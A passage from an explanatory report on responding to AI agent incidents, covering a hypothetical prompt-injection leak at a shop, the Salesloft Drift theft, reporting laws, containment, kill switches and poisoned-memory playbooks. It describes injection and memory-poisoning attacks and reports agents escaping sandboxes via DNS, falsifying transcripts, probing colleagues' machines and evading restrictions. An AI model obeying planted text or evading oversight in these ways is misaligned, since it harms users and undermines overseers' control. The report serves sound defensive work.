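The range is valid only if the rate really was constant, and there are several ways it might not have been:

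- The attacker may have edited the planted line to make it work better.
- The provider may have updated the model, or the shop may have changed its instructions.
- The missing week may have followed a sale, when more customers ask about refunds.
- The agent may have saved the instruction to memory, which would make later leaks more likely.

The shop can look for such changes by comparing the two weeks of surviving logs. Twenty leaks in each week would fit a constant rate. If the earlier week had 35 leaks and the later one had five, the missing week before them could easily have had many more than 20. Even an equal split can't rule out a change on the day before the surviving logs begin.

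The search may also have missed leaks. If the agent had leaked in 1% of re-runs on typical tickets, the surviving logs should contain about 280 leaks. Finding only 40 would suggest that the agent was also leaking in a way the search didn't cover, such as through a second address.

Before relying on an estimate, the shop should check whether another system kept a longer record. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period for the logs of systems that agents act on. If the mail server kept its log that long, the shop could count the emails sent to the outside address during the missing week.

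| Question | Lower bound | Constant-rate estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How many emails leaked records? | 40 | About 60 | 14,040, at one email per ticket |
| How many customers' records got out? | Those in the 40 emails | About half as many again | 90,000 |

The upper bound is much higher for customers than for emails because the agent's key gave it read access to the whole database, and a single email in the missing week could have contained thousands of records.

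A regulator may well ask about the 90,000. Because it deleted the logs, the shop can't show that the other customers' records stayed private. If regulators accepted only proven leaks, a company that kept no logs would have the fewest victims to report. But writing to 90,000 people when perhaps 60 records leaked would alarm many of them needlessly and might lead them to ignore the next warning. It seems reasonable for the shop to give the regulator both bounds and the estimate, write at once to the customers in the 40 emails, and decide about the rest after looking for other records of the missing week.

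### How the Salesloft Drift theft spread

A large theft in August 2025 shows how far an incident can spread through one AI product's connections. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. These businesses connect Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The connections use OAuth tokens, which let one program act inside another without a password.

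According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, Google's security firm Mandiant traced the theft to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store code. An intruder had access to this account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence team, reports that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder then searched that data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. In the graph, each stolen record could contain an arrow to another system. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

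When Google published its advisory on 26 August, Salesloft believed the theft had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Its investigators had found that on 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

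Salesloft's first answer was a lower bound because it covered only the misuse that investigators had found by then. A list of Drift's connections would have shown the email tokens from the start. Larsen and colleagues don't count the victims, but their team told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). That number is closer to an upper bound, since some of those organisations may not have been affected.

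The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, one of the victims, found that the intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the text of its customer support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

Cloudflare used both bounds. It searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers or staff had pasted into support cases. It saw no suspicious use of any of them but replaced them all. It also told customers to treat as compromised anything they had ever shared in a support case, including passwords for other companies' systems that Cloudflare could not check.

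The intruder was a conventional thief who didn't need to fool a language model, so the case is evidence about an AI product's connections rather than how models behave. Familiar response methods worked. Google published the intruder's network addresses so that customers could search their logs for them, and companies revoked tokens and checked the stolen data for secrets.

### Whom to tell first

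The people who can still prevent harm should be told about an incident first. In the Drift case, Salesloft revoked the tokens three days before Cloudflare heard it was a victim. Cloudflare's customers heard ten days later, on 2 September, but by then Cloudflare had already replaced the tokens it had found.

For the shop, a sensible order might be:

1. The company that hosts the outside mailbox, which may be able to freeze it, and any company whose passwords or keys were in the leaked records.
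2. The provider, which can preserve its logs and check whether other customers' agents have read the same planted text.
3. The customers whose records were in the 40 emails, with a list of what each email contained.
4. The authorities, by the legal deadline or earlier.
5. Other customers, if the shop can't narrow the upper bound.

If an agent has acted on someone else's system, its operator also has to tell that system's owner. The TechRadar piece counts roughly 30 cases that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. Because several of those parties were notified late, the piece advises companies to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors and to make sure an AI developer can find the right person to contact. It also advises an affected company to report the event as an ordinary intrusion, whatever the developer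 calls it.

The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) notes that when an agent exceeds its limits, both the organisation that built or deployed it and the victim whose data leaked may be liable. It recommends checking duties under contracts and under privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection and product safety rules.

### The main reporting rules

Several new laws require companies to report AI incidents, but they cover different companies and different kinds of harm.

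| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has happened; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
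| EU AI Act, Article 73, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Model developers that signed it | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
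| Ordinary breach law | Organisations that hold personal data | Someone gets hold of personal data without authority | Varies by place |

The two American AI laws are aimed at disasters. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

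- unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

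California's definition also begins with the theft or alteration of weights and loss of control, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises it. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill uses the same thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

These thresholds are hard to meet. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face intrusion, so if New York's law had been in force, only the category for deception could have applied. Agents falsified some of their transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

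The two states differ more on timing than on content. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's 15 days. New York's period can also start before the developer is sure there was an incident, as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that there was. Under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack publishes, California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident.

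The EU AI Act covers less extreme harm. In the consolidated text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
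- serious harm to property or the environment

Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of personal data could arguably qualify if the system is high-risk. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and always within the deadline. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, so it may have to report before it starts repairs.

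A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, delayed the high-risk rules to the first date in the table for Annex III uses and the second for Annex I products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that the duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates. Most reports will go to national authorities, but if one company developed both the model and the system built on it, the report will usually go to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office also receives reports under the code of practice. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the deadlines for those reports.

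NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the agency's May workshop, advises against deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis. California and New York partly address this problem by letting developers amend a report later, and the EU does so by accepting an incomplete first report.

Responders can often work out the upper bound on the first day because it depends on permissions, but the lower bound may keep rising for weeks as they search the logs. The first report can therefore give a wide range, and later reports can narrow it.

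### Which rules apply to a deployer

The shop's leak falls mainly under ordinary breach law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require the shop to report anything, because it has never trained a frontier model. Its provider probably has, but 40 leaked emails fall far short of a critical safety incident. Both laws let members of the public file reports, so the shop could file one if it saw something more alarming.

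The EU AI Act defines "provider" more broadly than the AI industry usually does. The term covers a company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even if another company supplied the model. The shop could therefore count as the provider of its support agent and have to file any reports itself. This makes no difference to the refund emails, because the agent is probably not high-risk, but it could matter a great deal to a company that builds an agent to screen job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use.

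Legal 500 explains that American breach laws generally apply when someone acquires, without authority, particular kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers, financial account credentials or health records. If the leaked emails contained only names, home addresses and past orders, even ordinary breach law might not require the shop to report the leak in some states.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is broader. It covers any personal data and includes accidental disclosure, whether or not an attacker was involved. The version that took effect in 2018 gives a company 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company also has to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The report to the authority should include the approximate number of people affected, where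 possible, so the shop would need its estimate for the missing week within three days.

Some agent incidents fall outside all of these rules. The false tip to the Philadelphia police exposed no personal data and injured nobody, so it probably triggered none of them. Legal 500 gives the example of a tampered model that makes flawed decisions about thousands of people without exposing any records, and finds that existing law gives little guidance on whether the company has to tell them. The permission graph helps less with such an incident because responders have to count the decisions the model influenced as well as the data it could reach. If the shop's agent wrongly refused refunds for a month, the shop would have to review each refusal to find out which customers it owed money.

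## Stopping the agent, cleaning up and returning it to service

The shop revoked its support agent's keys within the first hour because this works whatever caused the leak, but staff have since had to answer up to 2,000 tickets a day themselves. Other ways of stopping an agent disrupt the business less, though most leave more of the agent running.

### Six ways to stop an agent

| Measure | Speed | What it leaves running | Evidence it may destroy | Work it breaks halfway |
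|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Seconds | Keys and tokens; helper agents and scheduled jobs on other machines | The machine's memory and temporary files | Whatever the agent was doing |
| Revoke its tokens | Immediate to an hour or more, depending on the service | The process, which gets refusals | Little, unless the agent overwrites files while it retries | Any task that needs the access, including other programs' tasks if they share the account |
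| Cut one tool | Seconds, if the harness checks every call | All other tools; anyone using a stolen key outside the harness | Little | Tasks that need the tool |
| Switch to read-only | As for tokens | Reading, and any leak through reading | Little | Tasks that end in a change, such as a refund |
| Require human approval | As soon as the harness applies the rule | Every action that needs no approval | Little | None, but a queue builds up |
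| Halt every similar agent | Seconds with a central switch, hours by hand | Stolen keys; notes that agents left behind | Memory on many machines, if the halt ends processes | Every service that depends on the agents |

Ending the process is usually a bad first step, because the agent's keys still work afterward and the machine's memory is lost unless someone has already copied it.

Read-only access may not stop an agent from disclosing data, which is how the shop's agent did harm. An agent that can open web pages, for instance, can put a customer's details into the web address it requests, and the site's owner can read them in the server's log.

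Human approval works better for rare actions than for common ones. At one minute per email, checking 2,000 replies a day takes 33 hours of work, which requires more than four full-time staff. The approval screen also has to show the recipient.

Halting similar agents is the most expensive measure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for safer environments, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays.

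### Work that stops halfway

Suppose the shop's refunds agent pays a customer, marks the order as refunded and then emails a confirmation. If responders stop it just after the payment, the order won't yet be marked as refunded, and whoever picks it up next may refund it again. Database software can undo an incomplete change within one system, but these steps involve a payment company, the shop's database and a mail server, and no single program can undo all of them.

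Stopping the agent may leave few tasks unfinished. If the support agent works around the clock and spends three minutes on each ticket, about four of its 2,000 daily tickets are in progress at any moment. Staff can find them in the harness's record and finish them by hand. When an agent is doing no serious harm, responders can instead stop giving it new tickets and let it finish the current ones. That would be a mistake during a leak, since finishing any of those four tickets might cause another leak.

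Saul finds that companies improvise at this stage and can do more damage than the attacker. He warns that killing an agent corrupts the systems that depend on its work, and that isolating the database it searches can take down production. He recommends that companies decide in advance, for each component, what they can switch off, how that would harm the business and who may accept that harm. He gives no figures, but this seems sensible however often such damage occurs.

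Older guidance is still useful for this decision. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61* lists six criteria from the 2012 edition: the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the need to keep services available, the time and resources required, how completely the measure works, and how long it will last. They apply whether the intruder is a person, malware or an agent.

### Why isolating a host is not enough

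Disconnecting an infected laptop works when the intruder needs that laptop. The shop's agent doesn't depend on one machine in the same way. Its harness runs on a rented server, its model runs at the provider, and its tools run in several other places. If responders isolate only the rented server, the incident can continue in at least four ways:

- A thief can use a copied key from any computer.
- A helper agent or scheduled job can carry on from another machine.
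- Software that keeps the service available may notice the missing agent and start a new copy.
- Another agent can act on a note that the first one left.

Participants in NIST's May workshop raised the same concern, according to ExecutiveGov, because a compromised agent can reach many tools and connected services. They want containment based on an agent's authorisation, which means setting the boundary around what its identity may do instead of around a machine. In practice, responders could work through these steps:

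1. List every account, key, token and delegated permission that the agent held during the incident.
2. Block the agent's identity at the service that issues its tokens, so that it cannot get new ones.
3. Revoke the tokens it already has and any it passed to other agents.
4. Tell the most sensitive systems to refuse the identity directly, in case the revocation has not reached them.
5. Try an old token from a safe machine and confirm that each system rejects it.

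Responders would do most of this for the clerk's stolen mailbox too, but the agent's list is harder to compile. Saul recommends keeping an inventory that lists a human owner, a business purpose and a tested revocation procedure for each identity. If the purpose isn't recorded, a responder who revokes the "shop-mailer" account to stop the support agent may not realise that this will also stop the newsletter and the stock-checking agent.

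TechRadar's opinion piece criticises the federal practices of October 2026 for omitting identity from the layers to monitor, which are the model, harness, host and network. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring advice, but the gap matters less for containment because the same practices include revoking credentials, as National Law Review reports.

### How much a valid token allows

A revoked token can keep working until it expires. Many services check only that a token's signature is genuine and that it has not expired, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it.

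Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default. Suppose responders end the support agent's process one second after it receives a new token, and a thief has a copy. At five calls a second, the thief can make

60 minutes × 60 seconds × 5 calls = 18,000 calls

before the token expires. If each call retrieves one customer's record, that is a fifth of the shop's 90,000 customers. A Microsoft community post gives a range of 60 to 90 minutes for access tokens, and 90 minutes would allow 27,000 calls. It also describes refresh tokens, which last 14 days or more and let a program obtain new access tokens. Responders have to revoke those as well, or the hour starts again.

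Shorter token lifetimes reduce the damage in proportion. At five database calls a second, a five-minute token allows 1,500 calls. Rate limits also help. The support agent handles fewer than two tickets a minute on average, so it doesn't need to make five calls a second.

Another remedy is for the issuer to notify services as soon as it cancels access. Microsoft does this through continuous access evaluation (CAE), which lets its identity service, Entra ID, and the services that accept its tokens exchange notices of events such as a disabled account. Insinuator (2026) explains that a service can then refuse a token at once, even if its signature is valid and it has not expired. Microsoft warns that without CAE, its Azure DevOps service may take up to an hour to react when someone deletes a user's account.

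CAE has been generally available since January 2022, but coverage has been narrower for accounts meant for programs, which agents often use. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities (preview)*, CAE covers programs that connect to Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's main interface for business data, but excludes "managed identities", accounts whose keys Microsoft's cloud handles automatically. In September 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) still described CAE as used by only some Microsoft 365 services. Responders should find out before an incident which of an agent's services react immediately. For the rest, they need a way to block the agent at the service.

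### OpenAI's 35-second halt

A company that controls the servers running a model can also cut off the model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced on 9 November 2026, that stops any job in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Each job gets an identification number when it starts and sends that number with every request to a model. The software running the model checks with Control Room before it replies and, once someone has ordered a halt, refuses all further requests from that job. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check there because researchers write and change their own experiment code all the time, which would make a safeguard inside that code unreliable, whereas only a few pieces of software run the models.

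The 35 seconds come from a cache of recent permissions, which helps the system handle the volume of requests. An agent making five calls a second could make 175 more calls in that time. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop responding to every job it covers. This is safer than letting them continue, but one fault could halt a lot of legitimate research.

The figure is OpenAI's own and covers only part of an emergency stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that the time is counted from when Control Room receives the order, and that the system covers research, not the models that customers use. The article also describes a September case in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address lookup system. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three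 minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An agent making five calls a second could make 45,000 in that time.

OpenAI's targets for deciding whether to stop an agent are much longer than 35 seconds. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could run for an hour before anyone orders it stopped. The federal practices recommend shutting down affected runs automatically, and MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop worried that agents would fail faster than people could respond. Automatic shutdown also stops some harmless work, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not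 published how many false alerts have led to a halt.

CIOL adds that the research process may continue after a halt, though it gets no more output from the model. This should help investigators, because the machine's memory survives. But a script that the agent has already started can keep running without the model, so responders still have to revoke its access and look for running programs.

The shop could build a small version of the same system. Its harness would check a switch before every model call and tool call, and stop if it got no response. The switch would not stop a thief who uses the agent's keys directly.

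### Finding and removing planted text

After containment, responders remove what the intruder left behind. Antivirus software can recognise a known malicious file by its hash, but a planted sentence contains no code to recognise and may work just as well after someone rewords or translates it. Responders therefore have to start from what the agent read in the runs where it misbehaved, then trace that text to everywhere the agent might have copied it.

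| Where the text may be | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as help articles | Compare the pages that leaking runs read with their edit history | Restore an earlier version, then rebuild the search index |
| The agent's memory | List every note that the agent saved after its first exposure to the text | Delete the suspect notes or restore an older copy |
| Tool descriptions | Compare them with the versions that someone approved | Restore the approved versions and require review of any change |
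| Notes for other agents | Search shared files, tickets, code comments and servers that agents can write to | Delete the notes and close the route |

After someone corrects the original page, an agent may still retrieve the old passage from its search index. Many agents use an index that stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, often with a copy of the text. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells responders to remove poisoned data and rebuild the embeddings. Responders can check the result by running the agent's own search and looking for the planted line.

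Research on memory attacks has shown that a false note saved in one session can influence later ones. The coalition's framework includes playbooks for two such attacks, MINJA and AgentPoison. A planted note stays until someone deletes it or the harness replaces it, so how long it lasts depends mostly on the harness. The note can also stay inactive for a long time. Suppose the harness retrieves it for one ticket in 5,000, and the agent obeys it once in 100 readings. The shop would see one leak per 500,000 tickets on average, or about one every 250 days. A month without a leak would therefore be almost no evidence that the note was gone.

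Notes that agents leave for each other can also persist, as those on OpenAI's message board did for about eight weeks. Deleting them is not enough if agents can still leave new ones.

At the shop, the planted line was live for 21 days and 42,000 tickets. If the agent saved a note after one ticket in 20, responders have 2,100 suspect notes. At 20 seconds each, reading them would take about 12 hours. Deleting them all would be quicker, but the shop would lose useful information, such as which customers need invoices in large print.

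The shop should stop every agent that can write to the affected data stores, then clean all the stores, and only then restart any agent. If the refunds agent is still running while the shop cleans the shared memory, it may save the false note again from a summary it read earlier.

### Repairing an agent without a patch

A programmer can fix an ordinary software defect by changing the faulty code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and no single one makes it follow instructions in untrusted text. Its provider can train it further to do this less often, but that may change its behaviour on other tasks. Microsoft describes the root cause of an AI failure as a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and users' inputs. An investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect, and Microsoft advises teams to proceed without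 waiting for certainty.

The shop can still repair the system around the model.

| What to change | Example at the shop | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The database key opens only the record of the customer on the ticket | The agent can still leak that record |
| Harness | It refuses to send email to any address except the customer's | An attacker can open a ticket from their own address |
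| Filters | A program removes passages addressed to an AI | The attacker can reword the passage |
| Standing instructions | The agent treats help articles as information, never as orders | The model may not follow the instruction |
| Model version | The shop switches to a version that resists planted text better | Other behaviour may change too |

The permission and harness changes are much stronger together. With both in place, a planted line that once put 90,000 records at risk could expose only one record per ticket. An attacker who opened a ticket could receive only their own record, provided that the shop had confirmed who they were. Neither protection depends on how the model behaves, so both would still work if the model were replaced.

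Filters and instructions are quicker to put in place but easier to defeat. Microsoft divides its repairs into three stages. Within the first hour, responders block known bad inputs or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related patterns and extend the protections to thousands of similar items. They then fix the source, for example by updating a classifier or adjusting the model, which may take longer because the earlier protections are already in place. Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs a necessary emergency tool but a losing long-term strategy, because attackers adapt.

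The Coalition for Secure AI recommends returning to a secure earlier version when the model itself is compromised, but Saul warns that a rollback can break services that depend on the newer version. An earlier version may also be easier to fool. The shop should test any change of model as it would a new agent.

### Recovery when the incident happens during training

If an agent misbehaves during training, the developer has an extra problem because the model may learn to repeat the behavior. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to a high score. If an agent gets a high score by breaking out of its test environment, and the developer keeps that run in the training data, the model may learn to break out more often. OpenAI faced this risk because some of its research model's training took place while agents were using the first message board.

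The federal practices call for "training-safe recovery", which National Law Review describes as recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. To avoid reinforcing the behaviour, a developer could discard the affected runs and restore a copy of the model from before those runs influenced it. The right copy may be hard to choose because the behaviour may have started well before anyone noticed it.

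The second aim rules out some repairs, such as penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning trace. Google did this by accident, and it can hide the behaviour without stopping it. A developer could instead change the environment so that the forbidden route no longer earns a reward, then check more than the reasoning trace to see whether the behaviour has declined.

### Tests before the restart

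The federal practices call for rebuilding the agent from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, software images and tool settings before restarting it. The shop doesn't hold the weights, but it can verify the rest. It should compare each file with a version that someone approved before the planted line appeared, because a recent backup may contain the attacker's changes. The Vanguard USA recommends that operators also confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work, and that senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

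The shop can then replay the recorded incident to see whether its new protections would have caught it. It feeds the saved tool calls to the monitor, with the email tool disconnected, and checks for an alert. It should also run the monitor on a normal day's tickets. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of tickets would produce 20 false alarms a day, and staff might soon start ignoring them.

OpenAI used replay before bringing back a model that worked on long tasks with little supervision. During a limited internal rollout, the model had repeatedly tried to get around restrictions. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI halted access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks and rebuilt part of its monitoring. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more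 of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI says the ones they missed were all low-severity.

That result is encouraging, but its value depends on who judges severity. In one missed case, the model had no good reason to explore other running machines under its user's name or to try to enter other employees' machines, but it did both, though it failed to get in. Many security teams would take this seriously if a person did it. Replaying known incidents is also a weak test of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of attack.

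For that, the shop needs varied inputs. It can reword the planted line, translate it, split it between two articles, or move it into a ticket, a memory or a tool's output. If it runs 2,995 such tests and sees no leak, it can be 95% confident that the leak rate for that mixture of inputs is below 0.1%. But if the tests cover 30 variants about 100 times each, the rate for any one variant could still be almost 3%. An attacker can keep trying new wording until something works and then use only that, rather than choosing variants at random.

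The shop should therefore ask some testers to try to break the system instead of sampling typical inputs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet, escape their limits or contact agents that should be isolated from them. The federal practices recommend using AI testers only where actions outside their scope could not harm critical systems. The shop's test copy has invented customers and no working email tool, so it would meet that condition.

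### Restarting in stages

Even good tests leave out much of what real customers do. A staged restart limits the harm from a mistake and gives the shop time to notice it.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Tickets a day | Days to reach 2,995 tickets |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Drafts | Write replies that staff check and send | 100 | 30 |
| Partial service | Send replies itself, while staff read them all the same day | 500 | 6 |
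| Full service | Answer every ticket, while staff read a sample | 2,000 | 1.5 |

These periods depend on the traffic at each stage. Thirty days at the draft stage may be too long, and the shop could move on sooner if it has tested the agent thoroughly. A month of ordinary tickets would reveal problems such as a new rule that blocks emails to a customer who has written from a second address. But a clean month would not prove that the agent resists planted text, because few customers send any.

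Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair but does not say how long it should last. A short watch is enough for some failures. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, running a few agents for a day with working monitors, before starting tens of thousands, might have shown that agents could still get online. Rarer failures need a longer watch, so the shop could keep extra checks on outgoing email for several months. Monitoring uses computing power for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security.

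Under the federal practices, operators should also record the decision to restart and the risk they have accepted. The shop might record that the agent will sometimes follow planted text, but that its permissions now limit what it can disclose. Before each stage, the shop should also decide what would make it stop the agent again, such as a single attempt to email an outside address, and name someone on every shift who may order the stop without asking a manager.

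## The playbooks that exist and what they leave out

A company planning for an agent incident can choose from several published guides. The main ones come from CISA (January 2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (October 2025), and NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency jointly (October 2026). OWASP also has a response guide, and Raunak and Cihon list several others that NIST drew on for its May 2026 workshop. The guides differ in purpose, and the shop would need parts of more than one to deal with its leak.

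### CISA's playbook for sharing information

CISA produced its playbook for attacks on AI through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies, other federal agencies and international partners. Raunak and Cihon borrow the playbook's definition of an incident, which applies NIST's test to AI. Under this definition, an incident endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that the AI enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. The shop's leak fits because a stranger's planted text exposed customers' records. The false tip to the Philadelphia police does not fit easily, since nobody attacked anything.

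The playbook is mainly about cooperation. Before finishing it, CISA held two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims as finding information worth sharing, agreeing how companies and government should contact each other, and identifying work they could do together. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that the first exercise lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system.

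These exercises helped CISA write the playbook, so they did not test the finished version. This kind of playbook could help the shop warn other companies about the planted text. It is less useful for technical work, such as deciding whether the agent's memory is clean.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI wrote its framework for readers including security leaders, engineers, incident responders and compliance staff. The framework covers only what is specific to AI and leaves everything else to existing guides such as NIST's. It sorts incidents by whether they affect data, models, deployment, infrastructure or users. Deployment incidents include prompt injection and "rogue agentic AI", which means an agent taking unexpected actions. The framework's example is an agent that closes a curtain because the user said "thanks".

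The framework's advice on containment depends on how the system works. For an agent, responders should disable tools and tighten its authorisation. For a model with memory, they should reset the memory and isolate sessions. In both cases, they should copy the evidence first. The framework also includes a sample table of responsibilities, in which an AI engineer takes a model offline and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. A table like this could have helped OpenAI in September, when staff were unsure whether to stop an agent that had reached an outside chatbot.

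The advice on checking a repair is less detailed. The Coalition includes trying to reproduce the attack in its list of checks but does not say how many times to try, which matters a great deal for a leak as rare as the shop's.

### A playbook for poisoned memory, step by step

The framework ends its guidance with six sample playbooks. One deals with MINJA (memory injection attack), in which an attacker asks the agent questions that lead it to save false reasoning to its memory, which the attacker cannot access. In one research example, a medical agent saved false reasoning about a patient. When someone later asked about that patient, the agent retrieved the reasoning and used it to justify the wrong treatment.

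| Step | What responders should do | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor | Analyse new memory entries for drift in meaning, duplicates and signs of an attack | Principle: no threshold, and no method for measuring drift |
| 2. Decide | Judge whether an entry is suspicious | Principle: no criteria |
| 3. Quarantine | Suspend access to the poisoned part of the memory and isolate the current session from users | Instruction, if the harness allows it |
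| 4. Alert | Send analysts a copy of the memory, the logs and the suspected attacker's questions | Instruction |
| 5. Analyse | Compare the entry with earlier harmless ones to confirm the attack | Partly an instruction: a method, but no standard of proof |
| 6. Repair | Delete or relabel the entries; retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected its planning | Partly an instruction: no test for when a reset is necessary |
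| 7. Record | Log the incident in a database of security events | Instruction |

The first two steps are the weakest, and all the others depend on them. A team with no way to recognise a poisoned entry could follow steps 3 to 7 perfectly and still achieve nothing.

The playbook also looks more automatic than it is. The Coalition wrote its samples in the style of CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that people or software can carry out. CACAO actions contain commands, but none of the actions in the MINJA playbook does. The playbook uses "decision" steps and an "incident-response" label that aren't in the framework's own lists of what CACAO allows, so software built for the standard might reject it. Followed literally, the workflow ends as soon as one memory entry looks harmless, although the first step calls for continuous monitoring. The sample for poisoned training data is more concrete.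 It names a program to run and classifies a data point as anomalous if its score is above 0.85.

Suppose the shop uses the MINJA playbook after finding the note "this customer is owed £500" in the memory that its support and refunds agents share. Responders would block access to the note, study it, delete it and log the incident. The playbook has no step for checking whether the refunds agent has already paid the £500. It also has no steps for stopping other agents that might save the note again from a summary, or for testing the agents before putting them back into use.

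The Coalition's prompt-injection playbook has a similar gap when applied to the shop's original leak. Its response depends on where the injected text came from. For text in a retrieved document, such as the help article, responders filter the document or lower its ranking, then alert the security team. They disable the agent only if the injected text is in the agent's own configuration. The support agent would therefore keep its email key, and responders would have no instruction to search for earlier leaks. The main part of the framework mentions disabling tools and revoking leaked keys, but a responder working only from the sample playbook would not see this.

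The most complete sample covers stolen cloud credentials and has little to do with AI. The 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, which exposed the data of more than 106 million people, used the same method. Responders isolate the server, disable its keys, remove excessive permissions, use access logs to find out how much data left, and notify regulators and customers. The shop needs almost all of these steps. This sample is probably better because security teams have handled many such breaches, while the samples for memory attacks draw on research demonstrations.

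The Coalition advises companies to hold quarterly tabletop exercises and to time their technical drills. Its case studies describe attacks but don't show teams using these playbooks.

### What "super intelligence" means in US documents

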